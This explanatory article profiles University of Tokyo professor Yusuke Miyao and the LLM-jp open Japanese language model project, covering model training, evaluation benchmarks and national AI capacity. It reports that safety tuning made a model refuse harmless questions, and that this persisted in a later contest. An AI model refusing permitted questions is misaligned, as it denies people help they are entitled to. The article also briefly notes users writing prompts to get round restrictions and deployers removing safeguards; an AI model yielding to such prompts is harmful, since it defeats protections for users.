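# Yusuke Miyao on open Japanese language models and Japan's AI capacity

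## Miyao, the founding of LLM-jp and what he said in 2023

Yusuke Miyao is a professor at the University of Tokyo who works on natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language. According to the speaker biographies for NII's *Japanese Symposium on Open Large Language Models*, he taught at the university from 2001 and took his doctorate there in 2006. He became an associate professor at the National Institute of Informatics (NII), a national research institute in Tokyo, in 2010 and returned to the university as a full professor in 2018. He specialises in syntactic parsing, the use of programs to work out the grammatical structure of sentences. According to its web page, the University of Tokyo's *Natural Language Processing and Computational Linguistics*, his laboratory aims to go beyond making useful software and find out how language works and,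 through that, how people understand the world.

Miyao also leads tuning and evaluation in LLM-jp, the Japanese research community that has built open language models since May 2023. In April 2024 NII opened a Research and Development Center for Large Language Models (LLMC) to lead that work. A staff chart in NII Today's *Collaboration over Competition* (2024) lists Miyao as a visiting professor and one of the centre's eight scientific directors, with research on tuning and network design. He listed both the centre and the university as affiliations on the title slide of Miyao (2025), *Assessing the Japanese Language Understanding Capabilities of LLMs*.

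Miyao's statements from 2023 are few and mostly technical. The best-known arguments for a Japanese model come from his colleague Sadao Kurohashi, who directs both NII and the LLMC.

### Language models and degrees of openness

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, and so able to write and answer questions. Miyao explained the idea in a talk of 12 May 2023, whose slides NII hosts: Miyao, in *大規模言語モデルの原理と可能性* ("The principles and potential of large language models"), took the opening of Natsume Sōseki's novel *I Am a Cat*, stopped after "I am a cat. As for my name," and asked what comes next. A language model gives every candidate word a probability. The probability of a whole text is then the product of the probabilities of its words, each one conditional on the words before it:

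p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The program gives high scores to text that a person might plausibly have written. It writes by picking a likely next word, adding it to the text and repeating.

The hard part is the number of possible contexts. Older N-gram models looked only at the last few words and counted. Miyao calculated that with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a model of word pairs needs 100 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), a model of triples a trillion, and a model of four-word sequences ten thousand trillion. Counting also treats two phrases as unrelated when they differ only in spelling or a comma. Neural networks avoid this by turning each word into a vector, a list of numbers, so that words with similar meanings are close together.

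The Transformer, the design behind current LLMs, then revises each word's vector using the other words. It multiplies the vector of word i by three learned matrices to get a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The match between qᵢ and kⱼ determines a weight aᵢⱼ, and the new vector for word i is the weighted sum of all the values, Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ. Because every word can be compared with every other, distant words are linked as directly as neighbouring ones.

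Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the first and most expensive, the model learns from a very large body of text. It can then write fluently, but when asked a question it may simply continue the text instead of answering as the user expects. Post-training, or tuning, makes it follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, typically by showing it examples of requests with good answers. At the NII symposium, Jun Suzuki of Tohoku University, who works on LLM-jp's pre-training, described a third stage between these two, called "mid-training", which is meant to improve skills such as mathematics and coding.

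Developers differ in how much of this they release. People can send text to a closed model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, and read its replies. An open-weight model comes with its trained parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can run it, inspect its internal numbers and tune it further. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and methods. LLM-jp's members complained in the project's paper, *LLM-jp* (2024), that outsiders no longer had access to the strongest models' architecture, pre-training text, training methods or tuning data.

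### Kurohashi's argument and the start of LLM-jp

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. On 14 March 2023, Japan's Association for Natural Language Processing held an emergency panel titled "Will ChatGPT put an end to natural language processing?" at its annual meeting. Kurohashi, then a Kyoto University professor and an adviser to NII's director, was a panelist. In *LLM-jp*, a lecture given the following year, Kurohashi (2024) showed his panel slides again, so his reasons are on record in his own words.

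His answer to the title was that the old NLP would end and a new one would begin. He listed parsing (Miyao's speciality), summarisation, machine translation and dialogue systems among the old field's tasks. The new field would turn towards people and society: links with brain science, human emotion, how people come to understand or be persuaded, the education of a generation that grows up with AI, and the reliability of information. He also told the panel that there was no point in disparaging ChatGPT.

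Kurohashi argued that the new research required completely open LLMs. He added that ChatGPT had learned from very little Japanese text, and that Japanese culture and economic security were also at stake. He concluded that Japan needed its own open LLM, trained on enough good Japanese text as well as English. He closed by inviting everyone to build one together.

Kurohashi's reasons each support a different part of his conclusion. Research needs openness, but an open model from abroad would provide much of that. Culture and economic security are reasons to have a model under Japanese control, but a Japanese company could build one and keep it closed. Both sets of reasons are needed to support a model that is Japanese and fully open.

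The point about language was the easiest to check in 2023, and the evidence was mixed. The *LLM-jp* paper puts the Japanese share of the data behind GPT-3, a predecessor of the ChatGPT models, at 0.11%, and attributes weaker performance in Japanese to that share. In September 2023 Scientific American's *Why Japan Is Building Its Own Version of ChatGPT* quoted Keisuke Sakaguchi of Tohoku University, who had seen ChatGPT produce characters so rare that most Japanese readers would never have seen them. The article also described Rakuda, which ranked models on how well they answered open-ended questions about Japanese topics. OpenAI's GPT-4 came first and the best open Japanese model fourth. GPT-4 was also the judge, which makes its first place suspect, but Sam Passaglia, the physicist who co-founded the ranking, agreed that Japanese models were "far behind". He attributed the gap to resources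 and saw no technical barrier. A small share of Japanese text had therefore not stopped the largest American model from leading in Japanese. The article quotes several Japanese researchers on the case for a national model, but not Miyao.

Kurohashi became NII's director in April 2023, and the following month he and colleagues started a study group of about 30 NLP researchers, called LLM-jp. He later told NII Today that ChatGPT had made them realise they would get nowhere without studying LLMs first. The founders aimed to build large open models strong in Japanese and to find out how LLMs work. They agreed to publish their models, data, tools and technical documents, along with their discussions and failures. Anyone who accepted those terms could join, and more than 1,500 people had done so by June 2024.

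At first they divided the work among three groups: one to collect text, one to build models, and Miyao's to tune and evaluate them. According to *LLM-jp*, none of the model builders had solid experience of pre-training a model with more than 10 billion parameters across more than ten computing nodes. Even so, the plan printed in NII Today's *生成AIに挑む* (2023) ("Taking on generative AI") was to build a 13-billion-parameter model by the end of the year and later one with at least 175 billion parameters, roughly the size of GPT-3.

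The project's 2024 paper repeats Kurohashi's concerns in more detail. The project's members feared that Japanese culture would be overshadowed if models trained mainly on English became the world standard, and that Japan's intellectual assets would flow abroad if it relied entirely on foreign models. The paper is a collective text, so it does not show how much weight Miyao or any other member gave each concern.

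### Miyao's talk of 12 May 2023

Miyao gave his talk in the month LLM-jp began. Kurohashi had spoken of an ending, but Miyao wrote on one slide that, after much trial and error, language technology "has flown for the first time". He then asked why it can fly, how it differs from a bird (by which he meant a human being), what people can use it for, and how it could fly better. He wrote that much about LLMs and human language understanding was still unknown, and that the success of LLMs had made these questions more important.

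An aeroplane does not fly the way a bird does, and the comparison fits the rest of the talk. Miyao thought that LLMs probably do not understand or produce language by the same mechanism as people. Nobody had designed them to have feelings or a will, or to produce true statements. They still produce true statements fairly often, because human writing contains many facts and training stores some of that knowledge in the parameters, but nobody can rely on retrieving a particular fact. He judged that it would be hard to guarantee that a model's output is true using existing principles alone.

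As a remedy, he proposed connecting the model to other systems. He wrote that LLMs, as an interface, already handled language as well as people or better, and could remove the barrier between humans and machines. Developers can connect the model to a search engine or database for facts, or to a robot for physical action. For tasks that demand precision, a purpose-built system can do the work while the model handles the conversation. He acknowledged legal and ethical problems but left them out of the talk.

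Miyao was fairly relaxed about education. He expected that what schools teach would change little, or that teaching would become more effective, because using an LLM well takes language ability, logical and critical thinking, and expert knowledge. But he thought some confusion over assessment was unavoidable.

He was firmer about training specialists. He said the next generation of language models and their applications would require expertise in computer science to cut energy use, assure quality and widen the range of applications. Within NLP, he listed analysing models, improving training methods and preparing data. This need for trained people is the closest the slides come to the subject of domestic AI capacity, a country's own ability to train, study and run models. Miyao did not say that the specialists should be Japanese or work on a Japanese model, although as a Japanese professor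 speaking in Japanese about education, he presumably had Japan's students in mind.

Miyao ended by calling ChatGPT "one product, not the final form" and predicting that many other models and applications would follow. He expected gradual solutions to the faults that critics were pointing to: falsehoods, the cost of training and running models, bias, opacity and oversensitivity to the wording of a request. He gave no dates and, apart from his advice to add search or a database when facts matter, did not say how these problems would be solved.

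The slides include none of Kurohashi's national arguments about the share of Japanese in training data, culture, or economic security and dependence on American companies. No 2023 interview in which Miyao made such arguments has been found either. This is weak evidence about what he believed, since slides leave out what a speaker adds aloud and the subject that day was how the technology works. But the available record does not support attributing the arguments of March 2023 to him.

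### What his questions require

Miyao's questions are plausibly linked to LLM-jp's rule of publishing everything, some more strongly than others. This is an inference, as he does not make the link on the slides.

Researchers can find uses for an LLM with only access to a product, even a closed one. The same access allows some comparison with humans, since a researcher can give both the same sentences and compare their answers. Comparing how they learned is harder because the researcher has to know what text the model was trained on. Explaining why an LLM works requires both the trained network, which an open-weight model supplies, and the training text. Without that text, it is hard to tell whether a good answer reflects a general ability or a passage that appeared many times in training. To improve LLMs, researchers have to be able to train models themselves, or at least study in detail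 how others did it.

Access to the training data lets LLM-jp search it for passages that resemble something the model has written. In an example Kurohashi showed, the search tool returned two passages about the Japanese folk belief connecting catfish with earthquakes. It gave the source of each passage and the training step at which the model processed it, which was step 28,955 of 61,000 for one and step 168 for the other. The project wanted to use such searches to trace the causes of hallucination, the confident false statements that Miyao had listed among the models' faults in 2023. Nobody outside OpenAI could do this with ChatGPT. In a news release, NII gave this lack of access as the reason for its work, calling the major models a black box whose training data their makers kept private.

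Miyao's slide has only the phrase "black-box nature", which could refer to a company's secrecy about its model or to the difficulty of interpreting the model's billions of numbers. Full openness would remove the secrecy. The difficulty of interpretation would remain, but researchers would have better material for working on it.

Noah Smith, an American NLP researcher, wrote in an abstract for the NII symposium that most scientists can neither study nor improve the leading models, because the organisations that deploy them keep their data and training processes secret. This point is only implicit in Miyao's slides. But most of Miyao's questions could be studied as well with a model from OLMo, the Seattle-based open-model project that Smith helps direct, as with one from Tokyo. The exceptions are questions about Japanese itself, such as how a model learns to read it and how much Japanese text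 that takes.

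## 2024: transparency, safety and university access to large-scale training

Miyao's fullest public statement of 2024 is a joint interview in the September issue of NII Today with Satoshi Sekine, who leads LLM-jp's safety group. The interviewer asked about the transparency and reliability of LLMs because research on both is the LLMC's official task. Miyao first said that he specialises in neither.

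He then defined a reliable AI as one that people can trust when they use it as a tool. It should give accurate answers that fit what people intend and expect, and be able to explain the grounds for them. Tuning a model to avoid unethical output, such as discriminatory content, also builds trust.

The phrase "black-box nature" in his 2023 slides could be read in two ways, and his definition of transparency covers both. The final goal is to explain how an LLM produces its answers, which he thought might be as hard as explaining the human brain. Transparency also means that users can see which data the model learned from, how its developers tuned it, and what happens to the text they type in. He also included dealing properly with problems when they occur. LLM-jp's rule of publishing everything covers the data and the tuning, but the handling of user input depends on whoever runs the service.

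### Safety data, and a model that refused too much

Sekine's team wrote AnswerCarefully, a set of sensitive questions in Japanese with suitable answers, for tuning models to respond safely. Its categories come from Do-Not-Answer, an English dataset that divides risks into five types and 61 specific harms. Yusuke Oda, who reported to LLM-jp on the training of its largest model, gave an example of the effect in *Collaborative Development of Foundation Models at Japanese Academia* (2025). In a test, a user asked how to make a gun at home. The model began to list materials without the tuning, but with it replied that this was a crime and named the Japanese laws that apply.

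Sekine had already created more than 10,000 general instruction examples at the research institute RIKEN. Examples generated by a program or translated from English helped little, but the model's output improved at once with examples supplied by teachers of Japanese and professional writers. He gave no scores for this finding, but if it holds, it supports doing at least the tuning in Japanese, regardless of who trained the underlying model.

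Training a model on about 200 safety examples from AnswerCarefully had the side effect of making it refuse harmless questions that it had previously answered. Miyao's group found a tuning method that reduced the problem somewhat, but Sekine still considered it unsolved. He observed that a model that refused every question would be safe, but nobody would trust it.

Miyao thought the difficulty went beyond the choice of examples. His group assumed typical uses when teaching models what they normally should not say, and he called this quite insufficient in places. A researcher in a specialised field may need words that a general chatbot should avoid. The standards for safety, usefulness and reliability may therefore depend on what a model is for. He expected that both the original developers and the people who build models into systems would have to evaluate the models.

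An open model suits this division of labour because the people who deploy it can inspect the tuning data and retune the model for their own purposes. But they can also remove its safeguards, which Miyao did not discuss. In the same issue, Kurohashi predicted a cat-and-mouse game with users who write clever prompts to get round the restrictions.

### Hallucination and creativity

In 2023 Miyao judged that it would be hard to guarantee true output from an LLM, and in 2024 he gave a reason. Developers train an LLM to produce new strings of words, which is what a novelist wants from it. A hallucination is also a new string of words, and people call it a hallucination only when they compare it with the facts and find that it does not match. The model produces both by the same process, so in his view stopping hallucination would mean stopping creativity. He had earlier suggested connecting the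 model to a search engine as a remedy. He now also suggested checking its answer afterwards and generating it again if it is wrong.

The argument explains why next-word prediction alone cannot separate fact from fiction. It gives weaker support to the claim that new wording and falsehood must rise and fall together, because a model can state a falsehood by repeating its training text. Tuning can also change how often a model invents things. LLM-jp's *Resources*, a list of the project's meetings, includes a March 2024 talk by Sekine on reducing hallucinations that one set of instruction data had produced. Miyao himself said only that hallucinations were difficult to prevent at the core and that researchers were working on ways to reduce them.

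### Computers and money

The tuning and evaluation groups couldn't study a fully open Japanese model until someone had pre-trained one. LLM-jp released its first, with 13 billion parameters (13B), in October 2023. The project trained it on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), using 96 Nvidia A100 graphics processors (GPUs) on mdx, a computing platform run jointly by nine universities and two research institutes. A second version followed in April 2024, trained on 128 GPUs with better Japanese web text.

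The next model was to have 172 billion parameters (172B). Oda estimated that training at this scale takes hundreds to thousands of H100s, a newer and faster Nvidia GPU, which put it well beyond LLM-jp's share of mdx. In slides for an NII symposium on 25 September 2024, Kurohashi (2024) listed the computers available to the project that fiscal year:

| System | Operator | Period | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
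| mdx | Nine universities and two research institutes | April 2024 to March 2025 | 128 A100 |
| Google Cloud | Google | 15 April to 15 August 2024 | No figure given |
| TSUBAME 4.0 | Tokyo Institute of Technology | May to September 2024 | 200 H100 |
| Sakura Internet | Japanese cloud company | July 2024 | 264 H100 |
| Sakura Internet | Japanese cloud company | August 2024 to March 2025 | 800 H100 |

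The economy ministry paid for the Google computers through GENIAC, a programme that supports Japanese developers of generative AI, and a science ministry grant paid for Sakura's. University researchers gained access to training at this scale by pooling their work at a national institute, which used public money to rent most of the machines from companies. This created domestic capacity in people, data and funding, but part of the training ran on an American company's cloud, and the model's design was based on Meta's LLaMA 2.

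Kurohashi told NII Today that the LLMC was a five-year project with 700 million yen a year, excluding computing. The government had provided 4 billion yen for computing in a supplementary budget. He said the centre would have to build on its research results to secure more.

### Failures at large scale

Money did not supply experience. During training, developers watch the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the next token:

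loss = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

The loss, a measure of the model's error, should fall as the model learns. In a loss spike it suddenly jumps, and sometimes the team has to start again. Suzuki said that spikes become more frequent as models grow, that nobody fully understands why, and that problems absent from small models can appear in large ones. In a later lecture, *LLM-jp-3 and beyond*, Oda (2025) gave exploding gradients as the direct cause. The program uses gradients to determine which way to adjust each parameter. A high learning rate, meaning large adjustments, makes spikes more likely in deep networks, but a low rate slows training. A model usually recovers from a single spike, but many overlapping spikes tend to ruin the training run.

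A different fault did more damage in 2024. The program that adjusts the parameters, called Adam, changes each parameter θ roughly as follows:

θ ← θ − η · m / (√v + ε)

Here η is the learning rate, m a running average of the gradient and v a running average of its square. The small constant ε prevents division by zero, but if it is much larger than √v, it dominates the denominator and the steps become tiny. LLM-jp had set ε to 0.00001, the value in Meta's technical report on LLaMA 2. In a comparison, training was three times faster with 0.00000001. The team restarted its 1.8B, 13B and 172B runs, and Oda reported a huge loss of computing time and a delay to the whole series.

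The effect on the GENIAC grant was probably large, although no source gives a breakdown. NEDO, the government agency that ran the programme with the ministry, reports in its results summary, *オープンかつ日本語に強いGPT-3級大規模言語モデルの構築・事業成果概要*, that the plan was to train on 1.35 trillion tokens. The project completed about 400 billion during the grant period and continued on other machines.

This episode is also the best evidence from 2024 that publishing failures is useful. Meta had disclosed its setting, and LLM-jp still went wrong by following it. When LLM-jp reported its experiments to other Japanese developers, it learned that some of them had run into the same problem.

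### The 172B model

LLM-jp released a preview in September 2024, when about a third of the training was done. NII's *Full-Scratch Learning of a Large Language Model with Approximately 172 billion Parameters* called it the world's largest fully open model, although only approved applicants could use it, under a limited licence. Training finished on 13 December, after 2.1 trillion tokens, and LLM-jp released the full model on 24 December.

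NII's *A Fully Open Large Language Model with Approximately 172 Billion Parameters* compared the model with GPT-3.5, which powered the original free ChatGPT. The model scored 0.613 against GPT-3.5's 0.590 on llm-jp-eval, a collection of Japanese language tests assembled by LLM-jp, and 0.669 against 0.653 on the leaderboard used by GENIAC. The margins are small, but the model also led on the second test, which was not LLM-jp's own. By then OpenAI had released GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1, so LLM-jp had passed a two-year-old system but was still well behind the best.

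LLM-jp reported that the model averaged 7.57 out of ten on a Japanese version of MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 marks answers to open-ended questions. The model scored 9.56 in humanities but 4.85 in coding and 3.75 in mathematics.

NII found that seven of 181 answers to AnswerCarefully questions failed its safety criteria, a better result than GPT-4's. The comparison favours LLM-jp because it also uses AnswerCarefully data to tune its models. NII cautioned that nobody could guarantee safe output. On its own page for the model, LLM-jp described the released models as not tuned for safety, which contradicts the announcement.

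LLM-jp had released its smaller models under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that permits almost any use, but it placed special restrictions on the 172B model while still calling it open. Oda acknowledged that this drew public criticism. The following year LLM-jp adopted a policy of using Apache 2.0 and avoiding restrictions unless necessary.

### Public works or a trillion parameters

In NII Today, Miyao's colleagues gave several reasons for this effort. Rio Yokota of the Tokyo Institute of Technology, who worked on building the models, objected that a few very large companies were monopolising LLMs and withholding the technical details, so users could not fix problems they found. Suzuki feared that only researchers inside those companies would be able to work on the technology. He hoped LLM-jp's models might become a standard object of study worldwide, since hardly any others came with their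 training data, the order in which it was used, and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training).

Kurohashi described research that can't be done when a model's training data is undisclosed. With the checkpoints and the data order, researchers can follow how a model's representation of meaning changes during training. The project's search tool could also point users from an answer to the newspaper article it draws on, which might ease copyright disputes. On its own, this argument justifies a fully open model large enough to show the behaviour under study, but not necessarily the largest possible one.

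Suzuki and Kurohashi put different emphasis on model size. Suzuki said the LLMC was not trying to make the world's best LLM. In the English edition he calls it a "public utility", but his phrase in the Japanese edition is closer to "public works", meaning a state project that raises the general level. Companies and universities would start from its models, data and know-how, which would set the minimum for Japanese LLM technology. Kurohashi wanted to go on, if the budget allowed, to a model with more than a trillion parameters, the estimated scale of GPT-4, and to complete it in fiscal 2025, which ended in March 2026. The two aims are compatible, though they compete for the same computers, and the article on Suzuki and Yokota's work also mentions a trillion-parameter model as a more distant prospect.

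The trillion-parameter model did not appear on that schedule. Kurohashi's symposium slides in September 2024 listed future work on new architectures, models that handle images as well as text, and other Asian languages, but gave no target for size. Oda's plans of March 2025 did not include the trillion-parameter model either. By October 2025, LLM-jp's intended flagship had 32 billion parameters. A fiscal 2025 report from ABCI, a national supercomputing service for AI, lists new LLM-jp text models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters.

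Neither Kurohashi nor Oda gives a reason in these slides, but cost is a plausible one. Oda put the cost of training a 32B model on 10 trillion tokens at about $10 million. Computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so a trillion-parameter model that used all its parameters for every token would cost over $300 million to train on the same data. Training it on the 2.1 trillion tokens used for the 172B model would still cost around $65 million, compared with a 2024 computing budget worth about $26 million. A "mixture of experts" model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, would be cheaper.

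LLM-jp had also found a better use for its computers, which was to train smaller models on more data per parameter. The 172B model was trained on about 12 tokens per parameter, whereas the planned 32B model would be trained on more than 300. The project's best model on Oda's March 2025 chart was a mixture of experts built from the 13B model.

### Miyao's position and his other talks

In 2024, Miyao came closest to his colleagues' views on disclosure, since he included training data and tuning in his definition of transparency. But he described what users should be able to see, and did not argue that secrecy holds back university research. He is not on record that year as supporting the trillion-parameter plan, the public-works aim or Yokota's criticism of large companies.

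His other appearances that year were mostly technical. LLM-jp's list of meetings shows that he reported for the tuning and evaluation group eight times. He also co-authored *llm-jp-eval* (Han, Ueda and colleagues, 2024), a March conference talk that introduced the group's testing tool and noted how few benchmarks existed for Japanese.

At the September symposium, Miyao gave an example in which the second 13B model was asked to name its favourite fruit and, instead of answering, continued the text as if writing a web survey, including closing dates. He called the project's evaluation "still insufficient" and invited anyone interested in LLM research to join. The slides do not mention national capacity or dependence on foreign companies.

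After tuning, a new model with only 1.8 billion parameters scored 0.460 on llm-jp-eval, ahead of 0.388 for the tuned 13B model released that April. Much of the gain probably came from pre-training, since the new model was trained on about eight times as many tokens. But tuning alone raised the small model's score from 0.377 to 0.460. Oda estimates that tuning takes between one and 100 H100s, and pre-training between 100 and 10,000. Many more universities can therefore do tuning, the work Miyao leads, provided that someone else releases a pre-trained model.

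## 2025: measuring how well models know Japanese and Japan

Miyao's clearest public statement on language and cultural fit is his talk at the first Japanese Symposium on Open Large Language Models, which NII held on 25 and 26 November 2025. He presented what his group had built since the previous year, when he had called its evaluation insufficient. He concluded that evaluating and analysing local language abilities is "crucial for advancing multilingual LLMs and ensuring that progress extends beyond English". His argument for measurement applies to any language other than English, and developers in any country could act on the results.

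### Scoring with and without an AI judge

Miyao's group maintains two scoring tools. The older one, llm-jp-eval, turns existing datasets into prompts and compares each reply with a stored answer. It does not use an LLM as a judge, a choice Miyao presented as ensuring objectivity. Han and colleagues started it in 2024 with 12 datasets in eight categories. Miyao's 2025 slide lists more than 40 datasets in 15 categories, from grammatical analysis to Japanese versions of GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, two sets of expert-level questions. The Open Japanese LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking to which anyone can submit a model, also uses llm-jp-eval.

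This objectivity narrows what llm-jp-eval can cover. The benchmark includes only tasks with a known method of automatic scoring, according to Miyao's slides for NII LLMC (2024). A program can check a multiple-choice answer, but not whether a letter of apology is suitably polite.

The group evaluates open-ended answers with llm-jp-judge, which uses one LLM to score another's answers. Miyao co-wrote the paper that describes it, *llm-jp-judge* (Nakayama, Kodama and colleagues, 2025). The judge model, OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, takes a question and an answer, generates an explanation, and then scores the answer from one to five for accuracy, fluency, detail, relevance and overall quality.

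The team compared these marks with human ones, using ten models' answers to 101 questions. It averaged the marks for each model and calculated the correlation between the human and machine averages, where 1 is perfect. The correlation was 0.98 for relevance, 0.94 for overall quality, 0.92 for accuracy and 0.78 for detail, but only 0.48 for fluency. The judge also marked accuracy too generously, which the team considered a problem. Even when the correlation across ten averages is high, a judge that separates strong models from weak ones can still misrank two that are nearly equal.

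The human marks came from *日本語を対象とした LLMの大規模人手評価* ("Large-scale human evaluation of LLMs in Japanese"), another paper Miyao co-wrote. Inoue, Ando and colleagues collected and published human ratings of ten models' answers to 484 Japanese prompts, partly because earlier research had found that swapping the order of two answers greatly changed an AI judge's verdicts. Fifty-three raters and outside contractors did the work, according to NII LLMC (2025), with at least two people rating each answer.

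An audience member at the symposium asked how the group had chosen its AI judge and whether it had compared alternatives. In a written reply published by NII LLMC, the speaker said that users can switch to another judge, but did not explain the choice.

### The jculture scores

One of the group's new datasets, jculture, tests knowledge of Japanese culture. Miyao's example asks for the size of a shinsho, a pocket-sized paperback format. Each question has a reference answer, and a person or an LLM rates how correct and useful the model's reply is by comparison. Miyao showed scores for three models:

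| Model | Developer | Human judges | AI judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| llm-jp-3-8x13b | LLM-jp | 2.69 | 2.75 | +0.06 |
| GPT-4-0613 | OpenAI | 2.65 | 2.29 | −0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba | 2.28 | 2.27 | −0.01 |

The Japanese model ranked first with both the human raters and the AI judge, but its lead over GPT-4 was 0.04 in the human ratings and 0.46 in the AI judge's. Most of that difference arose because the AI judge scored GPT-4 0.36 lower than people did. GPT-4 was about level with the Japanese model in the human ratings, but about level with Qwen in the AI judge's. The Japanese model's lead over Qwen was similar in both, at 0.41 in the human ratings and 0.48 in the AI judge's.

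Miyao labelled the scores "informal evaluation results before publication", and his slide has no marking scale or number of questions. An invented example shows why the number matters. If marks for single answers had a standard deviation of 1 and the test had 400 questions, the standard error of the difference between two models' averages would be about

√(1/400 + 1/400) ≈ 0.07

A lead of 0.04 would then be well within chance. Such a lead would reach two standard errors with about 5,000 questions, or fewer if the models tended to do badly on the same questions. Chance is a much less likely explanation for a gap of 0.46, so the AI judge probably differed systematically from people. Miyao did not offer a cause, but GPT-4 may have phrased good answers less like the reference answers. *JuICE* (2026) addresses the general problem with a benchmark of answers whose cultural errors are marked, built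 to test whether AI judges can find them.

The human scores therefore suggest a tie with GPT-4 and a probable lead over Qwen. The GPT-4 version is an old one ("0613" means June 2023), and OpenAI had released GPT-5 before Miyao spoke. These scores also appear to be the only public ones for jculture. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026), which Miyao co-authored, evaluates the project's next models with llm-jp-eval and llm-jp-judge but not jculture.

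### Other tests of knowledge about Japan

LLM-jp looks weaker on a larger published test, *JamC-QA* (Oka, Shibata and Yoshida, 2025). Eleven people wrote its four-choice questions on Japanese culture, customs, regions, public administration, history, law and medicine. They could not draw questions from Wikipedia or similar sites, so that models trained on those pages would have no advantage. The team then dropped every question that at least four of eight weak models answered correctly, which left 1,045.

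| Model | Training | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sarashina2-8x70B | From scratch with much Japanese text | 0.688 |
| Sarashina2-70B | From scratch with much Japanese text | 0.681 |
| Llama 3.1 Swallow 70B | Llama 3.1 70B plus further Japanese training | 0.611 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Mainly English | 0.571 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Mainly English | 0.555 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Multilingual | 0.544 |
| LLM-jp-3 172B (beta) | From scratch with much Japanese text | 0.491 |
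| Llama 3.1 70B | Mainly English | 0.428 |

The most informative comparison is between Swallow and the Llama model it started from. Further training, largely on Japanese text, raised the score from 0.428 to 0.611, well above that of a Llama model almost six times the size. This is good evidence that training on Japanese text improves a model's knowledge of Japan. Japanese and foreign models had scored almost the same on JCommonsenseQA, an older test of general common sense.

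LLM-jp's result shows that training from scratch on Japanese isn't enough to score well. Its model, a beta version, scored lower than Qwen, which is less than half its size. It had the lowest scores of all eight models in law and public administration. It did better in customs, matching Nemotron and scoring higher than Qwen and the largest Llama. The top-scoring Sarashina models come from SB Intuitions, which also wrote the test, so their lead calls for some caution.

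Two smaller tests also suggest that further Japanese training helps. Tsutsumi and Jinnai, in *LLMは日本の民話を知っているか* ("Do LLMs know Japanese folklore?"), tested 31 models on 995 questions about yokai, the spirits and monsters of Japanese folklore. Models trained explicitly on Japanese generally beat English-centred ones, and versions of Llama 3 with extra Japanese training did especially well. Horie and colleagues (2026), in *JINIAC*, asked eight models to explain Japanese concepts such as wabi (austere beauty), apply them and compare them with foreign ones. Swallow models scored highest among the open models, but a closed model scored highest overall. The slides identify it as GPT-4o, but the list of tested models has Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead. Claude was also the judge.

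Japanese-trained models seem to have had a cultural advantage over foreign open models of the same generation. But Swallow gained much of that advantage by building on an American model. The cultural argument therefore supports collecting good Japanese text more strongly than pre-training a national model from scratch. None of these tests covers the strongest American models of late 2026.

### Models and students on the same exam

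In July 2025 Takami, Sekine and Miyao published *Evaluating Local LLMs on Japanese National University Entrance Examination Dataset*, which compares models with Japanese school-leavers. It uses physics, chemistry and biology papers from five years of the National Center Test, the multiple-choice exam that Japanese universities used until 2020. The exam's organisers publish average student scores, so the models' scores can be compared with them directly.

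The team chose three models of 12 to 14 billion parameters that can run on a single A100 GPU: LLM-jp's 13B model, Google's Gemma 3 and a Qwen model trained on the outputs of China's DeepSeek R1. It wanted small models because schools could run them on their own machines without sending pupils' data to an outside company. This reasoning supports using downloadable models from any country.

LLM-jp's model had the best score on only two of the 15 papers, both in physics. On the 2009 physics paper it got one question in 22 right. Gemma led on eight papers and tied for first on another. It was also the only model to match the students' average on a whole paper, scoring 51.9% on the 2005 biology paper against their 51.6%.

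The comparison put all three models at a disadvantage because they received only text. By the paper's count, only 83 of the 349 questions could be answered without a picture, and three of those were in physics. On the nine such questions in the 1993 chemistry exam, LLM-jp's model got five right and Gemma six. The students' averages also weight questions by their marks, while the models' scores are the percentage of questions answered correctly. Gemma's 2001 biology score of 29.17% looks like a copying error, since it is impossible with 27 questions and repeats the 1997 figure.

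These papers test science in Japanese and require little knowledge of Japan. The results are consistent with the jculture scores, but they show that an advantage in culture need not extend to other school subjects. Takami and colleagues thought that matching human performance more broadly might take models of around 100 billion parameters. A competition that Miyao advertised in his talk soon suggested that this estimate was too high for school mathematics.

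### Competitions and a thousand tuned models

LLM-jp has run two contests in tuning Japanese models and supplies participants with evaluation tools and computing. The first, from December 2024 to March 2025, had tracks in mathematics and safety. Teams presented their methods at LLM-jp's *The 1st Workshop on "Fine-tuning and Evaluation of Large Language Models"* (2025).

Okita, Katsumata and colleagues, including Miyao, analysed the competition's results in *Design and Analysis of a Mathematics and Safety Tuning Competition* (2026). In mathematics, teams did well by training on the outputs of powerful outside models and on large amounts of machine-generated data. Light tuning alone achieved little because the Japanese models lacked basic mathematical knowledge. In safety, training on pairs of better and worse answers helped, as did merging several models into one. Models still struggled with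 requests that look harmful but deserve an answer, the same excessive refusal that LLM-jp had encountered in 2024.

The second contest ran from October 2025 to March 2026 and had mathematics and freestyle tracks. In mathematics, only teams in the open division could use the organisers' computers. According to NII's report to ABCI, the top three teams, which scored 92.3%, 84.7% and 82.9% on secondary-school problems, had all used them, and NII concluded that supplying computers improves results. However, TohokuNLP's *Awarded 1st place in the Open Division* (2026) records that its team won that division but came second overall. The overall winner must have come from outside the open division and worked without the organisers' computers, which weakens the evidence for NII's conclusion.

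The Tohoku team had an experienced member in Jun Suzuki of the LLMC. Kudo, Hidaka and colleagues (2026), in *チーム dentaku FT-LLM 2026 (数学タスク) システム解説*, explain that they trained LLM-jp's 8-billion-parameter model on worked solutions from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. Much of the Japanese model's improvement in mathematics thus came from an American model, which it matched in later tests.

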